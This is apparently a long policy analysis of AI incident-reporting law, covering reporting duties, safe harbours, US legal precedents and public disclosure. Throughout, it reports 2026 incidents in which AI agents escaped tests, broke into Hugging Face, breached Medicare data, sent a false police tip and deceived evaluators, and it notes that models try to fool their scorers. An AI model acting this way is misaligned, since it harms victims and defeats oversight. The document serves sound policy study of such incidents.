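The first choice constrains most of the others. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will write a less candid report. They suggest a separate system for each goal. The states use one channel for both, so their reports will probably be better evidence that an incident happened than of why it happened.

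Compulsory reporting systems have had successes. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them.

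The same research shows that the effect of a reporting law depends heavily on how it defines what must be reported. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key too. States that closed this loophole had about 13% fewer complaints. Carmakers similarly exploited vague federal rules on safety defects. One manufacturer told investigators that a problem had nothing to do with safety and later recalled cars because of it. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" in the state AI laws gives a developer at least as much room to argue that it need not report something.

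The harm an incident causes is also a poor guide to how much people can learn from it. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The ratio may be different for AI, but a law triggered mainly by injuries will miss much of the useful evidence. Wei and Heim don't conclude that reporting every near miss should be compulsory. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and researchers broadly agree that it shouldn't lead to punishment. This evidence therefore supports a narrow duty to report serious harm, with voluntary channels for other incidents.

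CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a similar combination in 2024, with a third channel for reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. That channel would be useful for AI because outsiders such as Hugging Face and Transluce have spotted agents before the developer did, or when the developer did not.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, goes further than the nine-industry study by calling for compulsory reporting of near misses. One of its seven recommendations, a trial of safe harbours for early and candid reports, concerns legal protection. The other six respond fairly directly to what went wrong that summer.

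1. Near misses would become reportable. OpenAI's alarms of 27 June and 5 July would then have been the kind of event the law covers.
2. The duty would include training, evaluation and internal use. This matters because most of the known incidents happened in tests. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, by contrast, would create a compulsory regime for AI systems after deployment, which might not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face.
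3. Serious incidents and near misses would require an independent investigation, so a developer could no longer choose whether to admit someone like METR.
4. Developers would have to make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face had to work this out by comparing evidence with OpenAI.
5. The law would specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they had made them, and other companies would learn the lessons. The EU currently requires neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing with the rest of the industry.

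The third recommendation is probably the most valuable, because a company's first report is often wrong. Under a duty to file within 72 hours, officials would have received only OpenAI's first explanation of why its models attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation later corrected that explanation.

The recommendations don't include a clear duty to search for incidents. Preserving data makes a later search possible but doesn't ensure that anyone will do one. Illinois comes closer to such a duty. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, including their procedures for identifying incidents. An auditor could therefore ask a company that reported no incidents how it had searched for them.

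### Would a broad duty bury the serious cases?

The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad definitions make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and the CyberTipline shows that this can happen. But the CyberTipline's worst problems come from the volume of reports generated by thousands of online services with billions of users, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Even if there were 20 times as many incidents as the 44 that METR documented in May 2026, a small office could read the resulting 880 reports a year.

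A carelessly written law could still produce too many reports. Models in training try to fool their automated scorers extremely often, and a duty to report each attempt could easily produce millions of useless reports. The federal definition of a control near miss is a better starting point because it leaves out events that were never likely to become serious. A legislature could also set different deadlines, with 72 hours for a break-in at another organisation and a quarterly summary for near misses. The near misses could go into the quarterly summaries on internal use that the states already receive.

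Someone also has to sort the reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, treats how to sort incident information as one of the early decisions that will shape California's system for years. One of the paper's writers has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running the states' reporting systems, which should make it easier to hire people who can understand technical reports.

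The CyberTipline also suggests that a law should penalise useless reports as well as missing ones. California requires only four things: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could supply all of them without saying which model was involved or how it got out. A short first report is sensible while engineers are still containing the incident, but all three states let the developer decide whether to file a fuller one later.

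## The case for legal protection in exchange for disclosure

A legislature can fine a company for not filing a report, but making the company file a candid one is much harder. Supporters of legal protection want to make disclosure more attractive by offering companies that come forward promptly something in return, such as a smaller fine or a promise that nobody could read their reports out in court. The idea has support beyond the companies that would benefit. GovAI, which wants compulsory reporting of near misses, also wants governments to try out safe harbours.

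The main objection is that legal protection usually leaves someone worse off, possibly the victim. This objection is more serious for some types of protection than for others.

### Five kinds of protection

| Protection | What the company gains | What it still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced penalties | A regulator waives or cuts its fine | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Reporting privilege in court | Opponents can't use the report as evidence | The same facts, if opponents can prove them from logs or witnesses |
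| Public-records exemption | Journalists and rivals can't get the report from the agency that holds it | Subpoenas and leaks |
| Competition-law exemption | Rivals can exchange information without an antitrust suit | Anything a victim or a safety regulator might do |
| Immunity from private claims | Victims can't sue, or can recover less | Fines, unless the regulator waives those too |

A government that waives a fine gives up only its own claim, but one that grants immunity gives up the claims of other people, who have usually had no say in the bargain.

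A waiver is also worth little if nobody could have imposed the penalty. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may offer no clear way to hold AI companies responsible for their agents' break-ins. If so, a promise of lighter federal penalties would currently remove only a small and uncertain risk. AI developers probably have more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers.

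### When is silence cheaper?

The standard economic argument for rewarding disclosure comes from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a company has broken a rule. If it keeps quiet, the regulator catches it with probability p and fines it F, so silence costs pF on average. If the fine for companies that report themselves is slightly less than pF, reporting is cheaper.

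A reduced fine for companies that report their own violations barely weakens deterrence if it is set just below pF, the chance of being caught multiplied by the full fine. A company deciding whether to break the rule then expects to pay almost as much as before. With a 25% chance of being caught and a $40 million fine, for example, pF is $10 million, so the reduced fine could be $9.9 million.

Kaplow and Shavell identified two benefits of self-reporting. The regulator saves the effort of investigating companies that have confessed, and companies that dislike risk face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. In 1999 the economist Robert Innes added that a company that has reported can start repairing the damage at once. This third benefit may matter most for AI, because a rival's model may have the same weakness.

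The argument assumes that the company knows about its breach and that the regulator keeps looking for the ones nobody reports. It also treats the fine as the company's only cost. That last assumption is clearly wrong for an AI developer, which may also face lawsuits, legal bills and departing customers once an incident becomes known. If L stands for these other losses, r for the fine on a company that reports, and K for a reporter's other losses, the comparison becomes:

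- average cost of silence: p × (F + L)
- cost of reporting: r + K

Suppose a company that stays silent has a 25% chance of being found out. The fine is $40 million, and the company loses another $60 million whether it reports or someone else finds out. Staying silent costs 0.25 × $100 million, or $25 million on average. Reporting costs $60 million even if the regulator waives the whole fine. If the regulator changed only the fine for companies that report, it would have to pay this company more than $35 million to make reporting worthwhile.

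The next table changes one figure at a time and keeps the fine for reporters at zero.

| Change | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25m | $60m | Silence |
| Other losses fall to $20m, but only for companies that report | $25m | $20m | Reporting |
| Other losses fall to $20m for every company | $15m | $20m | Silence |
| Chance of discovery rises to 0.7 | $70m | $60m | Reporting |
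| Fine for silent companies rises to $200m | $65m | $60m | Reporting |

Legal protection encourages companies to disclose risks only if it depends on their doing so. Protecting every company would also reduce the losses of those that stay silent.

Protecting only the reporter works, but it slightly weakens deterrence, since an incident now costs the company $20 million instead of an average of $25 million. The regulator could recover most of the difference by charging reporters a little under $5 million. Victims don't necessarily lose. If all the other losses were compensation, victims would get an average of $15 million from a silent company and $20 million for certain from one that reported. However, victims who would have found out anyway do worse.

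Better detection avoids this drawback. Reporting becomes the cheaper choice for the company once the chance of discovery exceeds 0.6. Raising that chance to 0.7 also increases what an incident costs the company from $25 million to $60 million, which gives it more reason to prevent one. For AI incidents, regulators could raise the chance of discovery through outside audits, mandatory log-keeping and whistleblower protection.

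The state fines look small in this framework. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a company facing $60 million in other losses would find reporting cheaper only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 98%. Companies may be less willing to risk concealment than this suggests, because customers and juries tend to punish a cover-up more heavily than the original mistake. An honest company may also report simply because the law requires it.

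### Four American precedents

No single precedent covers all five kinds of protection.

| | Penalties | Privilege in court | Public records | Competition law | Private claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Limits on regulators' use of shared data | No new privilege | Exempt | Exempt | Barred if they concern the monitoring or sharing itself |
| Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act (1998) | None | Partial | Exempt for answers to special government requests | Exempt until 2001 | Harder to sue over an inaccurate statement |
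| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | None | Strong | Exempt | None | Unchanged |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audit policy (1995, revised 2000) | Large reductions | None | None | None | Unchanged |

#### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The 2015 Act lets companies monitor their own networks and exchange "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government. An indicator is information needed to identify or describe a threat, such as a software flaw or a method of getting past a security control. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

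In return, courts must dismiss lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that followed the Act's rules. A company that sends data to the federal government generally has to use a Department of Homeland Security system to get this protection. The data is exempt from public-records laws. Regulators can use it to help write new cybersecurity rules, but not to take enforcement action over the sender's lawful activities.

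These protections cover only the sharing of information. If a bank carelessly loses its customers' data and then tells other banks how the thieves got in, the customers can still sue over the carelessness, though not over the warning. In the example above, the Act would leave nearly all of the $60 million in place.

It would also cover only some AI incidents. The method that OpenAI's agents used to enter Hugging Face fits the definition of an indicator fairly well. But a model that deceives its evaluators, or sends the police a false tip through a public form, hasn't attacked a computer system, so the Act probably wouldn't protect a company that described that behaviour to a rival.

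Businesses still value it. It protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The think tank FDD (2026) argued in July that companies would hesitate to share their findings with Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, if doing so exposed them to liability or antitrust trouble.

The Act is still in force in early December 2026. Congress let it lapse on 1 October 2025 and revived it about six weeks later. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) reports that Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September 2026, set the current expiry date of 11 December. Sharing that takes place before the Act expires stays protected afterwards, but a company can't sensibly plan a new sharing programme around a law that Congress renews for a few months at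 a time.

#### The Year 2000 disclosure act

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. In 1998 companies needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would cope, but the suppliers' lawyers had good reasons to advise them not to say. A supplier that wrongly said its systems were ready could face a fraud claim, and if it disclosed a problem, the disclosure could be used against it as an admission. Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act that October, less than 15 months before the deadline.

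A company could label a written statement a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure". With some exceptions, opponents could not use the statement in court to prove that its contents were true. Anyone suing over a false statement about Year 2000 problems had to prove, to a high standard, that the statement was material and that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless about the truth. Companies could also exchange information to prevent failures without breaking antitrust law, but the exemption did not cover price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets.

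Congress excluded statements in securities filings and most sales pitches to consumers, where people rely heavily on a company's word. The protection also didn't cover the failures themselves. A supplier whose software failed on New Year's Day could still be sued, though a separate 1999 law generally gave it 30 days to respond to a complaint and another 60 to fix the problem before the case went ahead.

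The Act is an unusual precedent because it protected statements that companies made openly to customers and the public, whereas most arrangements proposed for AI are confidential. An AI developer might use similar protection to admit, for instance, that its monitoring can't read some of its agents' messages, a statement its lawyers would probably want worded more vaguely today.

The protection in the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act had an end date, in July 2001. AI risks have no fixed date like 1 January 2000, but an expiry date would still be useful in a first AI law because Congress would have to look at what companies had disclosed before renewing their protection. The history of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 suggests that the first term should be several years rather than several weeks.

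#### The Patient Safety Act

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It recommended protecting hospitals' internal analysis of mistakes from lawsuits, so that staff would discuss them honestly. Congress granted this protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

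A hospital that wants the protection works with a patient safety organisation, which the federal government must list. Insurers and health regulators can't act as one. The reports and analyses the hospital prepares for this organisation become "patient safety work product". Plaintiffs and licensing boards can't subpoena them or use them as evidence. A judge may release them for a criminal case only after examining them privately and finding that they contain material evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly leaks identifiable work product risks a fine, originally up to $10,000 per violation. Hospitals can't punish employees for reporting in good faith.

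The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or other original documents. A family can still get the record and question the surgeon, but can't read the hospital's conclusions about what went wrong.

The same line would be easy to draw for AI. The federal guidance of October 2026 calls for developers to provide tamper-resistant logs and after-action reports. Under a law like this one, the logs would stay available to a court and the after-action report would be privileged. But an agent's logs are much harder to read than a patient's chart. METR's investigators needed AI agents to get through the material at OpenAI, even with the company's help. A victim who received a million lines of logs without the developer's explanation might be unable to prove much, so the privilege would hurt an AI victim's case more than a patient's. Hoefer suggests that incident records could help courts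 tell foreseeable failures from new ones, and a strict privilege would keep the most helpful of those records from them.

Some courts have also refused to let hospitals use the privilege to withhold records that other laws require. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to protect a type of incident report that state rules required the hospital to produce. Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2017, where the state constitution gives patients a right to see records of harmful medical incidents. If Congress copied the Act for AI, the privilege probably wouldn't cover reports that California requires from developers. A company could file the basic facts with the state and send its candid analysis to a privileged body, which seems reasonable.

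#### The environmental audit policy

The EPA's audit policy, introduced in December 1995 and revised in 2000, comes closest to Kaplow and Shavell's model. It divides a fine into two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one for the money the company saved by breaking the rules. A company that meets nine conditions doesn't pay the first part, but the EPA can still collect the second, so confessing doesn't make the violation profitable.

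1. The company found the violation through an audit or a regular compliance system.
2. It was not already under a legal duty to do the monitoring that revealed the violation.
3. It told the EPA within 21 days of discovery.
4. It came forward before the agency or someone else was likely to find the violation anyway.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
6. It took steps to prevent a repeat.
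7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, and the violation was not part of a longer pattern across its sites.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or settlement.
9. It cooperated with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75% reduction in the part of the penalty based on the seriousness of the violation. The EPA also will not normally recommend prosecuting that company, though individual employees may still face charges and private groups can still sue.

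The 21 days start at discovery, which is when any officer, employee or agent of the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has occurred or may have occurred. Senior managers don't have to know about it.

The AI incidents of 2026 would have had mixed results under these conditions. Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did, so OpenAI would have failed the fourth condition. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old runs, which is the kind of effort the policy rewards. But a 21-day limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 2 September, eight days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it, well within the limit.

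The EPA had tried something simpler in 1991, a one-time amnesty for overdue reports on chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies must tell the agency immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. Many companies had old studies in their files that they should have submitted but hadn't. The EPA invited them to sign up by a deadline, search their files and hand over what they found in return for fixed penalties. They would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects on people and $6,000 for any other late study, up to a total of $1 million per company. The ordinary penalty was up to $25,000 for each day of violation.

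The cap meant that after handing over about 167 late animal studies, a company could submit the rest without paying more, so it had no reason to stop searching halfway. More than 100 companies signed up and handed over thousands of studies.

AI developers may also have unreported incidents in their old records. Anthropic and OpenAI have searched some of their past test runs for escapes, but a developer that hasn't might find incidents that could bring large penalties. A state could give all developers a few months to search their logs and report what they find for a small fixed penalty, with full penalties afterwards. This would work only if companies believed the offer wouldn't be repeated, since otherwise they could wait for the next one. It would also need a legal duty that covered old incidents, and the state laws now in force cover very few of them.

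### Proposals for AI

The economic model supports GovAI's recommended safe-harbour pilot when it is combined with the other measures in GovAI's package. Measures such as independent investigations raise the chance that a company that stays silent will be caught, and the safe harbour reduces the legal risk of disclosing first. Without those measures, a safe harbour would have to be far more generous to achieve the same result.

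A pilot could borrow most of its terms from the EPA. It might cover near misses in a developer's own tests, set a short deadline for reporting them, and exclude deliberate or repeated violations. Near misses are an easy place to start because no victim has to give up a claim. But a company that has harmed no one and has no legal duty faces little liability, so the reporting privilege may be worth more to it than the waived fine.

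Other proposals offer more protection, on different conditions. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which concerns AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use in their work. A developer would be immune from civil lawsuits over such a tool's errors if it published a model card, which describes how the model was trained and tested, and a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. The developer would also have to explain the tool's known failures to the professionals who use it. It could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified the redactions in writing. Immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

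The most promising term in the RISE Act is the duty to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. A developer that hid a dangerous error could lose its immunity, so the bill does exchange protection for disclosure of at least some failures. It would do little for incidents like those of 2026, none of which involved a tool used by a professional. It may also reduce what a client can recover, because it leaves her with a claim against her doctor or lawyer, whose insurance may be much smaller than the developer's resources.

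Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, has much weaker terms. It would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its safety protocol and transparency reports, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

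Under this bill, a developer would earn protection by publishing documents before anything went wrong, and could then stay silent about an escape or a near miss without losing that protection. This is the third row of the table of costs above, where every company's losses fall but silence still costs less than disclosure. The threshold is also odd, because a person hurt in a disaster with 100 victims could lose a claim that someone hurt in a smaller accident would keep. SB 315, the law Illinois actually enacted, relies on duties and fines.

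Texas already has a narrower defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system intended to encourage people to harm themselves. A company can defend itself against the state's attorney general if it discovered its own violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. This rewards companies for looking for problems, which most disclosure laws don't do, but it doesn't require them to tell other developers what they found.

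In June, the Ohio congressman Bob Latta (2026) proposed a competition-law exemption in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would let companies exchange information about serious AI security risks if they did so in good faith and only for security purposes. The risks include weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, models that escape human control and theft of model weights. Recipients would need internal controls to stop their staff from using the information for anything else, which is more than the Frontier Model Forum has publicly said it requires of its members.

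The exemption would be a defence that the company has to prove, so a plaintiff could still sue. Exchanging price or cost information would remain illegal, as would using the exchange to organise a boycott. The amendment would partly provide the guidance that Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum requested on distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its outputs. It covers distillation that creates a substantial risk of one of the listed dangers or benefits a "covered nation", a legal category that includes China. A commercial dispute with an American rival might not qualify.

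Its boldest provision would let companies exchange information to coordinate a delay in training or releasing models if they first gave the attorney general and the FTC written notice of the risk and of what they planned to restrict. The notice would be exempt from public-records requests, and officials could use it only to decide whether to ask a court for an injunction. This responds directly to the 1978 engineers' case, in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a reason for suppressing competition. The text exempts exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but it is less clear that it would protect the agreement to delay itself. Companies would want Congress to clarify this before they stopped a release together.

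Latta's amendment deals with what developers tell one another, so it would not help a company that reported an incident to the government and then faced a lawsuit from the victim.

### Whom did the White House's November advice protect?

President Trump's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, discussed legal relief on 12 November 2026, and news reports disagree about who would receive it.

An unnamed official said that a task force had asked agencies to limit liability for serious AI security incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article based on Bloomberg's reporting. The purpose, according to the article, was to get AI companies to report such incidents. If this is right, OpenAI might expect lenient treatment if it promptly reported another escape.

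Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. The task force referred to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes a hospital or bank that suffers an attack, not a developer whose agent carries one out.

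The account an administration spokesperson gave Reuters fits Geller's. CNA reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, talked at the meeting about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The anonymous official may have conflated the two subjects, or the Arabic summary may have lost something from Bloomberg's report. The official's explanation, that the standards agencies use to respond to cyber incidents may be out of date, also makes more sense for companies defending themselves against AI.

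So the advice protects victims of AI-driven attacks. A developer could benefit as a victim, such as when someone uses AI to break in and steal its models. In a repeat of the July attack, Hugging Face could qualify for relief, but OpenAI would not.

There is a fair argument for helping the victims. A hospital with good defences in 2025 may have no realistic chance against the hacking abilities of late 2026, and fining it would do little to improve its security. Its report might also identify a rogue agent before the developer noticed, as Hugging Face's did. But the advice doesn't bind courts or state regulators, and customers whose data the attackers took can still sue. EconoTimes reported that the November discussion covered possible approaches and produced no new rule or legal protection.

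The relief could also discourage reports if agencies gave it to every victim. In the earlier example, waiving the fine for everyone would cut the average cost of silence from $25 million to $15 million and leave the cost of reporting at $60 million. Agencies could avoid this by limiting the relief to companies that report within a set number of days.

Developers have received no comparable offer. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force took up developers' incident reports at its first meeting, in October, and also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. The committee's members would include the Justice Department and the FTC, so a developer's lawyer would want to know whether it will see the reports.

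## The case for public disclosure and liability instead of confidential channels

Legal protection may persuade a company to tell officials about an incident, but the customers, neighbours and victims who bear the risk may still hear nothing. Supporters of public disclosure think these people should be told directly. They argue that a confidential body that depends on companies' goodwill lets those companies decide what the public learns. They also oppose immunity, because a company that its victims can't sue has less reason to be careful. They point out that outsiders such as Hugging Face noticed some of the failures of 2026 first. They would rather publish comparable facts about each company, protect anyone who exposes a failure, and let the courts handle claims for damages.

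### What American factories have to publish

The best precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register of chemical pollution. Congress created it in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, as a late addition to a law on emergency planning. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) reports that the EPA and most environmental groups took little interest in the register. Publishing numbers seemed weak compared with legal limits backed by penalties.

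Under the original rules, a factory with at least ten full-time employees had to report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical it released into the air, water or ground. It had to report a chemical only if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it, or otherwise used more than 10,000. Most of this pollution was legal, and the Act set no penalty for large releases. The EPA publishes the figures under each factory's name. More than 21,000 facilities reported for 2023, according to the EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*.

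In 1985 the congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry denounced the figure as paranoid. The companies' first reports totaled 2.7 billion pounds, about 34 times as much. Graham and Miller credit these reports with adding momentum to the stricter clean air law of 1990. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched a website that ranked polluters by state or county, and the head of the chemical manufacturers' association quickly warned members that they would have to make further cuts.

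### Did pollution really fall?

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, but a plant can lower its reported figure without polluting any less. For example, it may reclassify recycling as part of production, which it doesn't have to report. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reported reductions in waste between 1991 and 1994 to paper changes like this. A plant can also drop just below the reporting threshold, so its remaining releases disappear from the total. In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated that this kind of non-reporting could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The two estimates cover different places and quantities, so they can't be added together.

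Changes in reporting rules can also raise the total. Reported releases rose by 1% in 2022, which EPA (2024) attributed to natural gas processing plants, many of them reporting for the first time.

Most factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, reported that its chromium emissions rose from 164 pounds in 2015 to 5,556 pounds in 2017. ProPublica found that the plant had counted chromium it bought as emissions, though most of it ended up on aircraft or in pollution controls. The EPA had queried the figures, but accepted the plant's assurance that they were accurate. ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk, and 29% of the 109 that replied admitted errors. The error rate for the whole register is probably lower, because facilities that overstate their pollution are more likely to be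 among the 200.

Some of the decline was real. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) found that oil refineries, which can't easily switch to unlisted chemicals, had become substantially cleaner. But Bui attributes much of the improvement to ordinary regulation of other pollutants, which reduced toxic releases as a side effect. Nobody had tracked toxic releases before the register began, so she had no earlier trend to compare against. She thinks publication helped mainly because state and local governments used the figures to regulate more strictly.

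*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a California Law Review article, is harsher, concluding that the register has not led to meaningful reductions and that disclosure works best when it feeds into legal action. The point about legal action is convincing, but the verdict on the register seems too strong. If the early totals helped pass the 1990 law, publication deserves some credit for the cuts that law required.

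A similar programme for greenhouse gases, which began in 2010, provides better evidence. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* finds that power plants covered by the programme cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7%, though some owners showed signs of strategic behaviour. Tomar (2023) estimates a 7.9% fall in emissions across industrial facilities, apparently because managers compared their plants with those of their peers. INPO gives nuclear executives the same kind of comparison in private, so Tomar's result is better evidence for common measurements than for publicity.

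The way the register measures pollution also affects what companies do. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found that when states publicised the data, the weight of chemicals released fell but the health risks hardly changed. The register counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen, and executives wanted to get off the lists of top polluters as cheaply as they could.

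A public register of AI incidents could easily go wrong in the same ways. A developer could call an escape "expected test behaviour", or lower its count by searching fewer logs. The register would therefore have to show how many runs each company had searched and how serious each event was, and someone would have to check the entries. Checking may well be worthwhile. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) links the improvement to a 2001 change in the EPA's rules.

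### Sources the company doesn't control

| Source | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Incidents and risks that managers know about and keep quiet | Events that nobody in the company has noticed |
| Outside researchers | Jailbreaks, leaked training data and other flaws in models they can use | Internal tests and unreleased models |
| Public incident databases | Failures that recur across companies | Anything that journalists and volunteers haven't heard about |
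| Affected people | Break-ins, wrong decisions and other harm to themselves | Near misses, and often whose model was responsible |

#### Employees

California's SB 53 gives special protection to staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), lets them report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can deal with the problem, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a dismissed employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees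 who report a violation of SB 53.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 have serious gaps. The 50-casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk also applies to them, so an employee who fears 49 deaths may have no protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue. The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when danger is imminent. It also leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, who do much of the safety testing. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

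Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to tell the attorney general in late May 2026 that an agent was getting onto the internet without permission. To be sure of protection, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agent posed a catastrophic danger or that OpenAI had broken the law. Either would have been hard to show at that point.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and reports of security vulnerabilities. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

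#### Outside researchers

A researcher who probes a model for flaws may break the developer's terms of use, and the developer can close her account or threaten to sue. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the federal hacking law. But the policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and it may not cover research into problems such as bias, which aren't security flaws in the usual sense.

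*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Researchers would describe flaws on a standard form, and a coordinating centre would pass each report to every developer it might concern, which would be especially useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

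Public disclosure doesn't have to be immediate. In 2023 researchers found that ChatGPT would reveal fragments of its training data, including people's contact details, if they told it to repeat a single word forever. They informed OpenAI, waited about 90 days and then published.

#### Public databases and affected people

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he says it laid some of the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, but that companies and governments have not shared incidents as he had hoped. Public databases therefore depend heavily on the news, which makes their totals hard to interpret. Incidents in the OECD's database rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), but this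 may be because AI failed more often or because journalists paid more attention.

McGregor recommends that governments start by collecting AI security incidents, because they have long experience with security data and would meet less opposition. This approach is politically sensible, but it would probably leave out the visa applications and the false police tip, because the models used public forms in those cases.

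Reports from users and victims matter most for open-weight models, because a developer can't observe what a model does on someone else's computer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The paper says incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy models. However, victims can only report what they notice, and Services Australia didn't notice the Medicare breach.

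### Lawsuits and insurers as sources of information

A plaintiff whose case survives the early stages can obtain a company's internal documents. In 1999 a West Virginia farmer sued the chemical company DuPont over the deaths of his cattle. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained company files about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, and sent evidence to the EPA in 2001. The evidence included signs from 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. The EPA accused DuPont of violating its duty to report chemical risks, the same duty covered by the agency's 1991 amnesty, and DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement in 2005. The lawsuit uncovered information that neither the duty nor the amnesty had produced, but it did so 20 years late.

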